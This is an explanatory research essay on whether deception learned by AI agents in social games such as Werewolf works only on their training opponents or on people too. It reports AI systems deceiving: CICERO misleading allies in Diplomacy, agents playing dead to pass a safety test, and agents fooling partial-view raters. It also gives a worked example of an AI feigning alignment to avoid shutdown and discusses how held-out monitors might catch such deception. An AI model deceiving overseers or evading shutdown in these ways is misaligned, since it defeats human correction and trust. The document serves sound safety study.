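# Does deception learned against AI opponents exploit those opponents, or does it work on anyone?

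## What the dispute is about

AI agents that learn by playing games against other AIs often learn to deceive. They bluff, accuse players they know to be innocent, and withhold information that would hurt them. Researchers disagree about what such an agent has learned. It may have found weaknesses in the particular AIs it practised against, in which case its deception should fail against anyone else, including people. Or it may have learned a more general ability to make others believe false things.

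Researchers now use the party game Werewolf to train language models. In the version used in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), two werewolves who know each other hide among four villagers. Each night the werewolves choose a player to kill. Each day every living player speaks once, and then they all vote on whom to execute. The villagers win once both werewolves are dead, and the werewolves win as soon as the villagers no longer outnumber them. Suppose a developer trains a model as a werewolf, always against the same AI, until it escapes the vote far more often than it did at the start. The dispute is about whether the model would still get away with it if a person played one of the villagers. He and colleagues did not test their model against people, but when they tested it against an AI it had never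 met, the advantage that training had given the hidden side (the secret minority, here the werewolves) disappeared.

An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses what to do or say; for a language model, the rule is the neural network. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent acts and receives a score, and a training program adjusts the network to make the choices that led to good scores more likely. The training program used by He and colleagues played each starting deal eight times, compared the results, and made the model more likely to repeat what it had said and done in the better games. The score was based on who won, with a penalty for garbled moves. It did not directly reward or penalize lying, so the model would learn to lie more if lying helped it win.

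A *training opponent* is an AI that the agent plays against while it learns. In *self-play*, the agent faces copies or earlier versions of itself. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), for example, a single language model played every part in Werewolf, and the reward depended on which team won. The trained model raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%, increasingly by posing as a villager with a plausible role. The *target* of a deception is whoever the agent means to mislead. During training the target is always a training opponent, but when the agent later plays against people, any target is a person.

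### Belief and deception

An AI can be misled only if it has something like beliefs. Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, but for this dispute it is enough to treat a belief as a state that tracks how the world is and guides what its holder does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a similar view, held by the philosopher Fred Dretske, and a creature that doesn't meet its standard for belief. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and so steer them down toward oxygen-poor water. The magnets track something about the world and guide movement, but Dretske denied that the bacteria have full beliefs, because a believer needs many such tracking systems working together, some of them formed by learning.

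People have beliefs, but it is less clear whether language models do. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as an open possibility that models represent whether sentences are true and that this helps determine their output. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises the worry that an internal state hardly looks like a belief if it guides a model's behaviour under one wording of a question but not another.

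Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested that worry in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked each model about 500 cases in each of three fields, one of which was Werewolf transcripts seen from the perspective of a player who was not the werewolf. They asked about every case in 16 ways, such as having the model give a probability, cast a vote, or accept or refuse a bet at stated odds. From some of the answers, they inferred a single number for how strongly the model believed, for example, that a certain player was the werewolf, and then tried to predict the other answers from that number. The predictions put the answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones.

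So a strong language model counts as having beliefs for present purposes, at least in settings like these. A weak one may not, which matters here because researchers often train against fairly small models. If an opponent's votes depend only weakly on any belief, a deceiver trained against it could learn to change votes without learning to change beliefs.

For deception itself, the most careful short definition comes from Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*. They define belief by behaviour: an agent believes something if it acts as though it knew the thing to be true and would have acted differently had it known the thing to be false. One agent then deceives another about some claim when three conditions hold:

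- the deceiver acts as it does in order to bring about the target's decision;
- the target believes the claim, and the claim is false;
- the deceiver does not believe the claim.

In plain words, to deceive is to cause or sustain a false belief because doing so pays.

Their worked example is a small war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the army knows which. It can defend or retreat. An enemy sees its choice and decides whether to attack, earning 1 point for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone. The army earns 2 points for not being attacked and 1 more for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. If the enemy attacks only armies that retreat, a weak army earns 1 point by retreating and 2 by defending as a strong one would. So it defends, the enemy leaves it alone as though it were strong, and all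 three conditions hold. The enemy has made no mistake, because leaving a defending army alone is right nine times in ten. A deception can therefore succeed without any defect in its target, as bluffs in poker do.

The definition excludes false beliefs caused by accident. A submarine that honestly reports the position of a minefield over a noisy channel may leave its listener with a false belief, and a tennis umpire may sincerely miscall a ball, but neither intends to deceive. Deception does not require a false sentence, though. An agent can also deceive by saying or doing something that the target will read as evidence for a falsehood, or by revealing only the truths that help it. Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour alone may not settle what an agent believes or intends.

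Other definitions require less. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025), a large survey, drops intention and defines deception by its effects. A signal must lead its receiver, human or AI, to a mistaken belief, and the receiver must act on that belief in a way that benefits the sender. The action must also make sense given the belief. This last condition is useful because it excludes a case that training against AIs could easily produce, in which a string of words triggers a defect in one model and makes it vote at random. The string wins games without deceiving anyone. Ward and colleagues' definition also excludes this case, since the model's vote wouldn't depend on what it believed.

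### The views and their predictions

On one view, most of what looks like learned deception consists of *opponent-specific exploits*, moves that work only because a particular opponent or family of opponents has some flaw or habit. In the game Werewolf, for example, if an AI villager always trusts the first player to claim a special role, the werewolf learns to claim one first. Against a villager who distrusts early claims, the same move gives the werewolf no advantage, or even puts it at a disadvantage.

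On the rival view, training builds a *belief-manipulation skill*, an ability to create useful false beliefs in targets that reason in different ways. The agent has learned what evidence others are looking at, what they will conclude from it, and which conclusion helps it. An earlier version of this idea comes from primate research. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* describes the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which holds that competition within social groups selected for larger brains and tactical deception. However, *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* judges the link between social life and cognitive ability still unclear. If competition in AI training works in a similar way, the advantage should persist when the target changes, including from an AI to a person.

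The relevant measure is how much training raises the win rate against each target. The raw win rate is misleading because it also depends on the opponent's skill. A trained werewolf may win less often against a new opponent because that opponent is better at Werewolf, even if the werewolf has kept everything it learned. It may also win often against a weak new opponent that it would have beaten without training.

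There is room between these positions, and it seems to me the wrong place to be dogmatic would be at either end. 

An agent may learn a deceptive strategy that works on people and AIs generally, but deliver it in a way that suits the opponents it trained against. For example, accusing a player whose innocence nobody can prove could work in any group, while the agent tunes the timing, force and wording of the accusation to its listeners. If this intermediate view is right, the agent's advantage from deception should shrink against new opponents, shrink less if they resemble the old ones, and return after a little practice, because the agent only has to relearn the delivery. An agent that had learned only one opponent's flaws would have to learn to deceive new opponents from scratch.

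### Who leans which way

Park and colleagues' survey *AI Deception* (2023) treats game-playing systems as warnings about what AI can do to people. Its main example is CICERO, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and conquest, and intended to be largely honest. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised to protect England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany they were ready to attack. The survey also describes AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player, which sent troops to places it had no plan to attack, and a negotiating agent that feigned interest in items it did not want so that it could later "concede" them. From these cases, the survey goes on to warn of fraud, election tampering, and systems that behave well during safety tests in order to be released.

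These examples show that trained systems deceive, and that some have deceived people. They are weaker evidence about whether deception learned against one target works on another. CICERO learned its dialogue from human games, and one of the survey's Werewolf systems learned from human players' logs, so neither had to use on people a deception it had learned only against AIs. Another case in the survey fits the view that learned deception exploits a particular target. AI agents learned to play dead to get past a test designed to eliminate fast-replicating variants, and that trick has no obvious use against anything else.

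Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, also lean toward the view that learned deception works on anyone. From a review of 18 papers about deception in games, they call the mechanisms "directly transferable" to higher-stakes settings, and they compare agents built for social deduction games with disinformation campaigns. Their argument rests on similarity of method, but two systems with the same training method and objective can still depend on quite different weaknesses in their targets. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Its 16 volunteers played Werewolf with AI agents and cast fewer votes against the trained speaker than against the other agents, though six of the seven players in each game were AIs.

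Several other papers from 2026 emphasize how learned strategies fit particular opponents. He and colleagues swapped opponents and concluded that learned deception adapts to the training opponent. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found that models learn to read other players more reliably than to influence them. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) studied hide-and-seek with two hiding places, where the seeker scores by matching the hider's choice and the hider by avoiding a match. Over matches of 50 rounds, a model trained by reinforcement learning averaged 38.3 points as seeker and 33.4 as hider against a program that repeats a winning choice and switches after a loss. Against the language model GPT-5.4, it averaged −8.6 and −17.5. This shows that a high score against a predictable opponent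 is a poor guide to performance against others, but it bears on deception only indirectly, because nobody lies in this game and Xie and colleagues had no matching scores from before the training.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models respond to each other's announcements. The models announced their moves before making them, in six games of ten rounds each. In mixed groups, some models treated an announcement as a binding commitment and others treated it as non-binding, which led to payoff gaps that appeared in the first round and lasted to the end. The same false announcement can therefore deceive one model but not another. Shi and colleagues did not train the models for these games, so their finding is about how targets differ and does not establish what models learn from training.

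### A new target, a new game, a new motive

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether a deception works on a new target, whether the deceiver can also deceive in a new game, and whether it would deceive outside games.

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), AI agents competed for contracts by bidding to a client, always played by GPT-4o, and rewrote their own strategies after seeing how each session went. Strategies that agents developed in a single scenario, with encouragement to mislead, did well in nine unfamiliar ones, and two of the models won every time. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is a "transferable meta-strategy". However, the industries and bids changed between scenarios while the client did not, so strategies that exploited a tendency of GPT-4o, such as favoring confident promises, would produce the same result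 as a general skill at deception.

The dispute between exploits and general skill is about whether an agent's deception works on a new target. Whether the agent is willing to deceive that target is a separate question, because it may have the skill without the willingness, or the reverse. The models in *Four Bridges* (2026) deceived without any instruction to do so, and the paper speculates that if training gave them this disposition, it is "unlikely to be specific to our game". The game seems to matter more in Shi and colleagues' results, where Claude-Opus-4.6 never broke an announcement in one game but broke 61.9% of them in another.

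The answer matters to people who supervise AI, because agents can deceive supervisors too. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) reports that training agents for task success under raters who saw only part of the record raised the rate of deception to nearly 100% in every task. Those raters were, in effect, the training opponents. If the agents learned to exploit those particular raters, a new supervisor with different habits and a fuller view of the record should catch much of the deception, and a laboratory would benefit from keeping some of its monitors out of training. If the agents learned a general skill, a new supervisor will help much less. The answer also affects how to interpret safety tests that use an AI in place of a person. If deception relies mostly on exploits, an agent that fails to fool the AI may still fool the person, and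 one that fools the AI may not fool the person.

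## What a deceptive move needs from its target

Whether a deception works on a new target depends on what it needed from the old one. The target notices what the deceiver says or does, interprets it based on its own expectations of how guilty and innocent players behave, becomes more or less suspicious, and then acts on that suspicion, for example by voting. The deceiver controls only its own words and actions, and targets can easily differ in each step that follows. One may miss an accusation that another notices. Two targets that notice it may draw opposite conclusions, or draw the same conclusion but vote differently because one wants to be surer before acting.

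Some moves change a target's vote by means other than changing its beliefs. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) offers a test that considers the same game, except that the target can see the fact in question. If the deceiver could still sway the target's decision in that game, the deceiver's influence does not come only from what the target believes about that fact.

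In their example, a human must decide whether to shut down an AI. The AI is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with the human, and only the AI knows which. It gains 10 points by staying on and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. It also gains 1 point for helping if aligned or not helping if unaligned, and loses 1 for doing the opposite. If the AI helped only when it was aligned, the human would do best to shut down any AI that did not help. Faced with such a human, an unaligned AI does best to help as well. Helping keeps it running only because the human cannot see that it is unaligned. If the human could see this, the AI's behaviour would make no difference to the decision.

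A string of words that makes one model vote at random does not deceive that model, since it would work just as well on a villager who had already seen the werewolf's card.

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli also prove that nobody has an incentive to deceive an agent about a fact the agent observes whenever it makes a decision. A new target may therefore resist a deception because it sees more than the training opponents did, even if it reasons no better.

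### One accusation, two targets

A false signal, such as a werewolf's accusation against a villager, works or fails depending on how often the target expects such signals from players hiding their role, compared with ordinary players.

Suppose target A thinks there is a 30% chance that a player is on the hidden side, and that player then loudly accuses someone else. A expects loud accusations from 20% of hidden players and 60% of ordinary ones, perhaps because most of the werewolves it has met kept quiet. Out of 100 such players, A would expect 30 to be hidden, and it would expect accusations from 6 of those 30 and from 42 of the 70 ordinary players. Since only 6 of the 48 accusers would be hidden, A's suspicion falls from 30% to 12.5%.

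Target B expects accusations from 70% of hidden players and 40% of ordinary ones. By the same count, that makes 21 hidden accusers and 28 ordinary ones, so an accusation raises B's suspicion to 21 in 49, or about 43%. If the accuser is hidden, the same accusation that deceives A makes B more suspicious.

This calculation is Bayes' rule, which in its general form reads:

new suspicion = (prior × rate among hidden) ÷ (prior × rate among hidden + (1 − prior) × rate among ordinary)

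The *prior* is the target's suspicion before the accusation. Whether suspicion rises or falls depends only on which of the two rates is higher. A target that expected accusations equally often from both sides would learn nothing from an accusation, and its suspicion would stay at 30%. Milgrom (1981) calls such an observation neutral in *Good News and Bad News*, an economics paper about how people respond to information.

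Target A may have made no mistake. If 20% of hidden players really accuse people, A is right to be less suspicious of an accuser, because seven in eight accusers are innocent. A hidden player who accuses someone benefits because most other hidden players don't.

An agent that trains against A, though, will learn to accuse in every game, because accusing lowers A's suspicion. If every hidden player did the same, there would be 30 hidden accusers and 42 ordinary ones, and a target that knew this would raise its suspicion of an accuser to about 42%. A's suspicion stays at 12.5% only if its expectations never change. So the agent's success may depend on A being unable to learn, as is normal when a developer trains one AI against a fixed opponent.

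A change in belief also doesn't always change a vote. Suppose both targets vote against anyone they think is more than 25% likely to be hidden. Before the accusation, both would have voted against the player. Afterwards, only B would, so the accusation helps with A and doesn't change B's vote. If the threshold were 40%, neither would have voted against the player before the accusation, but B would afterwards, so the accusation would only hurt the player. An experiment that records only wins and losses can miss large changes in belief, and can make a move look harmless when it has raised suspicion.

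### Targets that do not follow Bayes' rule

Strong language models can follow Bayes' rule closely when they have the relevant numbers. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with urns of coloured chips. Each model received the contents of the urns, a prior, the colour of a chip drawn in public, a description of a reporter, and the reporter's hedged account of another chip. In nine of ten model configurations, the model combined this evidence correctly to within rounding.

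The fit to Bayesian updating is looser when evidence comes without numbers, as it does in conversation. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six language models evidence in three instalments from the records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. When the pieces of evidence in a case were roughly independent, the researchers could estimate what a Bayesian court would believe. The larger models' beliefs correlated moderately with those estimates, while the smaller models' beliefs were more scattered.

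Cheng and colleagues also changed the order of the evidence, putting either the most or the least incriminating pieces first. A Bayesian who has heard all the evidence should reach the same belief either way. The order somewhat affected the models' beliefs, which suggests that a deceiver could sometimes influence them without hiding or inventing anything.

People depart from Bayes' rule too, and psychologists and economists have proposed formulas for how they do it. A *conservative* updater stops somewhere between its prior and the Bayesian answer. A *motivated* updater does something similar, but how far it moves depends on how it trades accuracy against the comfort of staying near a belief it prefers. Grether's model, named after an economist, raises the prior to a power α and the likelihood of the evidence to a power β. With α below 1 the target neglects its prior, with β below 1 it makes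 too little of the evidence, and with β above 1 it makes too much. Here is what several of these rules do to targets A and B after the accusation, starting from 30%:

| How the target updates | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 12.5% | 42.9% |
| Conservative, moving half as far | 21.3% | 36.4% |
| Too little weight on evidence (α = 1, β = 0.5) | 19.8% | 36.2% |
| Too much weight on evidence (α = 1, β = 2) | 4.5% | 56.8% |

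These rules change how far suspicion moves, but not its direction. A deceiver that knows what a target expects can therefore choose the right move without knowing exactly how the target updates, although it may misjudge whether the move will be enough. If it is wrong about what the target expects, it may choose a move that makes things worse. For false signalling, then, a new target with different expectations is a bigger problem than one that only updates more or less strongly.

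There may be no single kind of target that is hardest to persuade, so developers cannot count on getting around these differences by training a deceiver against it. Cheng and colleagues cite a result by the economists De Clippel and Zhang that, within a broad class of distorted updating rules, no two rules have a fixed ranking across all persuasion problems. A target that is harder to mislead in one situation may therefore be easier to mislead in another.

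### What silence means

A deceiver can also succeed by telling the truth selectively. Suppose a seller has an item whose quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely. The seller knows the quality and can either prove it at no cost or say nothing, but cannot lie. The buyer pays a price equal to the quality it expects.

A naive buyer infers nothing from a seller's silence and pays the average value of all the items, 2.5. Sellers with items of quality 3 and 4 then provide proof, and those with items of quality 1 and 2 stay silent. The silent sellers' items are worth 1.5 on average, so the buyer overpays by an average of 1.

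A sceptical buyer asks which sellers would stay silent. A seller with an item of quality 4 would not, because proving its quality earns more than being grouped with worse items. So a silent seller's item is 3 at most, and the average of the remaining qualities is 2. A seller with an item of quality 3 would then prove it too, which leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5. A seller with an item of quality 2 would therefore also prove it. Only quality 1 remains, so the buyer pays 1 when the seller is silent. Economists call this process *unraveling*, and once buyers reason this way, a seller gains nothing by withholding.

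*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller says there are at least six, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said at least seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume that the box is empty. Grossman shows that even a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again cannot mislead a buyer who reasons this way.

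The result depends on strong assumptions. The buyer must be able to check the seller's claims easily and must know that the seller has the information. Milgrom reached the same conclusion and describes the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism". He notes that the buyer must also be able to detect that the seller is holding something back. In one version in his paper, the buyer can take in only a few pieces of evidence, so the seller shows the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest piece shown. It still doesn't learn what the rest contain, even though it isn't naive.

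Silence becomes much safer when innocent people also have reasons for it. Suppose the example instead has eight sellers, two at each quality, and only one of each pair has proof. The sellers who can prove quality 3 or 4 do so. The other six stay silent, and their items are worth about 2.17 on average. A buyer who reasons perfectly pays that amount when a seller is silent, so a seller who could have proved that an item was worth 1 gets more than twice its value. The seller with proof of quality 2 also does slightly better by staying silent. In Werewolf, many villagers have nothing useful to reveal, so a werewolf who withholds information can look just like them.

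Naive buyers can still reason well. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) defines a receiver's naive belief as what it would conclude if it thought the sender had disclosed everything, and contrasts this with what it concludes once it suspects concealment. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) analyses a receiver that weighs the evidence it is shown carefully but ignores how interested parties selected it. The paper proves that this receiver behaves exactly like a perfect Bayesian who believes the selection was unrelated to the evidence. The receiver calculates correctly from a wrong belief about how others behave, much like target A when every hidden player has started to accuse.

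Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested how people treat silence in a simple laboratory game between a sender and a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were correct on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers treated silence as a bad sign, but underestimated how bad the withheld information was.

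*Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025) reports a market experiment in which sellers seemed sophisticated and buyers naive, even though both were recruited from the same pool. It also notes that in the disclosure experiment of Jin and colleagues, disclosure remained incomplete even when participants switched roles. People can apparently mislead others by withholding information, yet fail to recognize when others do the same to them.

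There is some reason to expect selective disclosure learned against AIs to work on people. If an AI learns to withhold bad news because its training opponents don't suspect that silence hides anything, it is exploiting a weakness that many people share. The tactic may stop working on people who get repeated feedback, since they can learn what silence usually means, but a single conversation with a stranger rarely provides that feedback.

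### Rewarding an agent for misleading others

An agent that learns only from winning and losing has to discover what its targets expect. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) instead rewarded agents directly for misleading other players, a method called Bayesian belief manipulation. Their agents were small neural networks that did not use language, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The formula for this reward is still useful because it shows explicitly what a deceiver needs to know about its target.

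The formula centres on a ratio called rho (ρ):

ρ = (how likely the act is from someone in the deceiver's true role) ÷ (how likely the act is overall)

The denominator averages over all the roles the player might have, weighting each by how likely the target currently thinks it is. Both probabilities are the deceiver's estimates of what the target would assign. Multiplying the target's current belief in the true role by ρ gives its new belief, so the act misleads the target if ρ is below 1 and gives the deceiver away if ρ is above 1. The agent receives a bonus of −log ρ, which is therefore positive when the act misleads the target and negative when it gives the deceiver away.

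For target A, a hidden player accuses with probability 0.2, and the overall probability of an accusation is 0.48, so the ratio is about 0.42 and the bonus for accusing is about +0.88. For target B, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.49, so the ratio is about 1.43 and the bonus is about −0.36. The bonus for keeping quiet would be about −0.43 against A and +0.53 against B. Two agents with identical networks and the same reward formula would therefore learn opposite habits if one trained against A and the other against B.

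To work out ρ, a deceiver needs *second-order beliefs*, or beliefs about what the target believes. It has to estimate how the target thinks each role would behave and what the target thinks the deceiver can see. In an example from Aitchison and colleagues, a soldier on the red team shoots at a general whom the blue team is trying to rescue. If a blue soldier knows that the red soldier can see the general, the shot is strong evidence that the shooter is red. If the blue soldier does not know the general is there, he may not realize the shooter is red.

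Under this reward, an agent gains almost nothing by trying to deceive a player who is already certain of its role, because that player's belief will hardly change. It also has no reason to pretend when it thinks nobody will read its actions as incriminating.

Aitchison and colleagues tested the method in a game they built, *Rescue the General*. In its main version, four blue soldiers know where a general is and try to drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier tries to find and kill him, and one green soldier earns points by cutting down trees. Soldiers can see only a few tiles around them and can communicate only by moving and shooting. Only the red soldier can see which team each soldier belongs to.

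Aitchison and colleagues trained two groups of four agents, each from a different random starting point. In one group, red players received the deception bonus with a weight of 0.5, which early tests suggested would supply about a quarter of their reward; in the other, nobody received it. Blue players assigned an average probability of 0.707 to other players' true roles when facing red players without the bonus, and 0.617 when facing red players with it. A blue player who knew only its own role and the number of players on each team would score 0.659, so they conclude that the deceivers left blue worse informed than if it had observed nothing.

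The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The margins of error were 0.08 for the lower figure and 0.07 for the higher one, so the two ranges overlap, and 0.659 falls inside both. Blue's accuracy dropped, as expected, but four agents per group are too few to show that blue would have done better without looking.

The effect on results was clearer but small. Red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21. Red gains 10 points for killing the general and loses 10 if blue rescues him, so it still lost most of its games. The improvement appeared only at the end of training. Blue took longer to learn to beat deceptive red players but eventually did as well against them as against the others. False beliefs about roles may not help red much if the blue players can still find each other and move the general.

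Red players without the bonus did not learn to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception was either less valuable to red than expected or too hard to discover. The green player became more and more deceptive, although it had no bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had learned to pose as green, which made blue hostile to any player that looked green, so green began to disguise itself too.

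The experiment is also a modest test of whether red's advantage carries over to new opponents. The scores came from games against opponents drawn from all eight training runs, so each red player mostly faced opponents it had not trained with. Red still had an advantage on average. However, the opponents all had the same design and had learned the same game by the same method, so they probably had similar expectations. An average over all eight runs also cannot show whether red did better against the opponents it trained with than against the rest.

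The more important limitation is that the deceiver learned to estimate the beliefs of the particular agents it trained with. Each agent had a second network, the *deception module*, which estimated what other players thought of that agent. During training, Aitchison and colleagues corrected those estimates using the other agents' actual predictions. In the earlier example, the module could learn from A's predictions that A associates accusations with innocence, but it would not have been trained to estimate what B thinks.

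After training, the agent could play without the module, using habits shaped by what its training opponents had believed. It could respond to events during a new game, but it had no separate estimate of a new target's beliefs to correct. An agent can therefore learn by explicitly modelling beliefs and still end up fitted to particular targets. For the skill to carry over to B, the agent would have to work out B's expectations during play or rely on expectations that A and B share.

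### Three sources of success

A learned deception can work by hiding information, by leading the target to infer something false, or by triggering a flaw in how the target processes what it sees. These methods should differ greatly in how well they work on a new target.

A deceiver *hides information* when it behaves so much like an innocent player that its behaviour gives little or nothing away. If deceivers and innocent players both make accusations 60% of the time, an accusation cannot help even a clever observer tell them apart. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) gives an example from The Chameleon, a game in which every player except one, the chameleon, knows a secret word. The others try to identify the chameleon, who can still win if caught by guessing the word. If the others choose what to say without regard to the word, no chameleon can learn anything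 about it from them. With four players and 16 possible words, they would find the chameleon by luck one time in four, and the chameleon would then fail to guess the word 15 times in 16. They would win about 23% of games, more than the language models in the experiment won by trying to give useful hints.

Hiding should survive a change of target, because it depends on the rules of the game and on how innocent players behave. Even a smarter target cannot infer what the deceiver's behavior doesn't reveal. Equilibrium bluffing in poker also relies on this, since the bluffs look the same as bets on strong hands. Hiding does not guarantee acquittal, because a group that distrusts quiet players may vote against a quiet werewolf, though it will vote against equally quiet villagers just as readily. Hiding also fails if the new target can see more, or if innocent people in the new setting behave differently.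 For instance, the silent seller no longer looks honest once every honest seller has proof.

*Steering inference* means choosing an act that the target will take as evidence for something false. Examples are the accusation that lowers A's suspicion and the silence that a naive buyer takes as a sign of average quality. Steering should work on a new target to the extent that its expectations are similar to the old target's. Some expectations are probably common to many people and to the AIs that learned from their writing, while others may be specific to a single model that has played thousands of games against copies of itself. If the expectations are different enough, steering backfires, as the accusation does with B. A deceiver that can learn the new target's expectations should be able to recover by changing what it says.

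When a deceiver *triggers a processing flaw*, the target makes an error that neither the evidence nor its expectations can justify. A string of words may disrupt a model's vote, or a particular order of evidence may push it toward a verdict it would not reach if the same evidence came in another order. In a non-verbal example, certain unusual positions cause otherwise superhuman Go programs to lose. This kind of deception should work on a new target only if that target has the same flaw. Two language models with similar training might share one, but a person is unlikely to be vulnerable to a string of words that works because of how one network processes text. Sensitivity to the order of evidence is less specific to one model, so exploiting it could work on a wider range of targets.

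A single speech can do all of these things at once, so researchers usually cannot tell them apart by reading it, but they could learn more by changing what the target knows. Telling the target who the werewolf is should defeat hiding and steering, but it would not stop a string of words that scrambles the vote whatever the target believes. Telling the target instead how often werewolves accuse people should weaken a false signal that relies on the target having the wrong rate in mind, but it would not help against a werewolf who accuses people exactly as often as villagers do.

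## How training produces exploits of one opponent

When an agent trains against an opponent that never changes, the opponent's habits are as fixed as the rules of the game, so training fits the agent to both. The policy that scores highest against that opponent is called the *best response*. If u(π, σ) is the average score of a policy π against an opponent σ, training searches for the π that maximizes u(π, σ). The formula includes no other opponent, so training doesn't penalize the agent for getting worse against everyone else.

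Even a slight flaw in the opponent can make the best response extreme. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, and a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1. Always playing paper earns an average of 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 points per game, always playing rock earns 0, and always playing scissors loses 0.10. Mixing in other moves earns less than paper alone, so the best response is to play paper every time. The equilibrium policy is to play each move a third of the time. Nobody can beat it on average, but it earns 0 against this opponent, so training moves the agent away from it. The resulting agent loses every game to anyone who always plays scissors.

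Behaving just like a villager should work on many targets, but a werewolf that trains against target A will stop doing it if accusing people wins even slightly more often against A.

Self-play weakens the tendency to exploit one opponent because the opponent learns too. If a network's werewolves start winning by claiming a special role first, its villagers start losing, so training makes them more suspicious of early claims, and the trick stops working. In idealized versions of self-play, this process provably ends at an equilibrium.

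Real training falls short of that ideal. A network corrects only the mistakes that its own games expose, so if its werewolves never try a certain lie, its villagers never learn to resist it. Training can also cycle through the same strategies, as when paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper and rock replaces scissors. And copies of one network can develop shared habits that no outsider has.

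### Agents that differed only in their random seed

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) made an early measurement of this problem in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained pairs of agents to play laser tag on a small map, where an agent scored a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light. They repeated the training several times, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. Then they had agents from different runs play each other.

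Pairs that had trained together scored 30.44 on average. Swapped pairs scored 20.03, a loss of 34%, although every agent had learned the same game by the same method. On two other maps, where the agents could see less, the losses were 62.5% and 71.7%.

These scores add up both players' points. They show that agents scored fewer hits in total when they faced an agent they hadn't trained with, presumably because each had come to rely on how its training partner moved. They don't show one player losing an advantage over the other. In two other games, one about collecting apples and one about reaching a destination, swapping partners barely lowered the scores. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that those games required no coordination. Deception is more like laser tag, since its success always depends on how someone else reacts.

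In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues saw something similar in simulated wrestling and penalty shootouts. After very long training, agents became good against particular types of opponent but did poorly against others, such as those trained with a different random seed. Win rates also rose and fell during training as each side adjusted to the other. One penalty taker learned to feint, moving quickly left and right near the ball to fool the goalkeeper. The goalkeeper had learned to move in response to the kicker, so the feint may have depended on how that goalkeeper reacted.

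Bansal and colleagues also found that the choice of opponents within self-play matters. In wrestling between humanoid figures, agents trained only against the newest version of their opponent won 25% of their games against agents from the other training schemes, while agents trained against versions drawn at random from the second half of training won 63%. Training against older versions makes an agent less likely to forget how to handle their tricks.

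An agent with a predictable partner may not need to learn to read that partner. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks. In one run, the third agent went to the third landmark in 99% of the successful episodes. When the researchers paired it with two simple programs that left only the landmark it chose least often free, the group covered all three landmarks just 2% of the time. Randomly reordering the agents in every episode kept them from relying on a given partner to behave in a fixed way, and made them much better at working with unfamiliar partners. The task was cooperative, but a deceiver that always faces the same villager has similarly little reason to learn to read villagers.

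### Winning more without learning more

These early agents were small networks that did not use language. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared training a language model against fixed opponents with training it through self-play, using tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simplified form of poker) and a negotiation game.

| Training step | Win rate against the fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | Self-play win rate against its own version from 16 steps earlier |
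|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

The win rate rose for the model with the fixed opponent but not for the self-play model. This doesn't show which model learned more, because a self-play win rate stays near 50% however much the model improves, as its opponent improves with it. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested the models on reasoning problems unrelated to the games. Training against fixed language models improved scores at first, but the gains then levelled off, which they attribute to the model finding strategies that exploit its opponent. Self-play on all three games raised the average score on eight reasoning tests from 34.0% to 44.5%, a larger gain than training against fixed opponents produced.

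The evidence of exploitation is that the model's win rate kept rising after its wider skills stopped improving. A rising win rate alone wouldn't be enough, since a model that was getting better at the game would also win more. The wider skills were mostly mathematical, so the result doesn't show that self-play builds a general ability to deceive.

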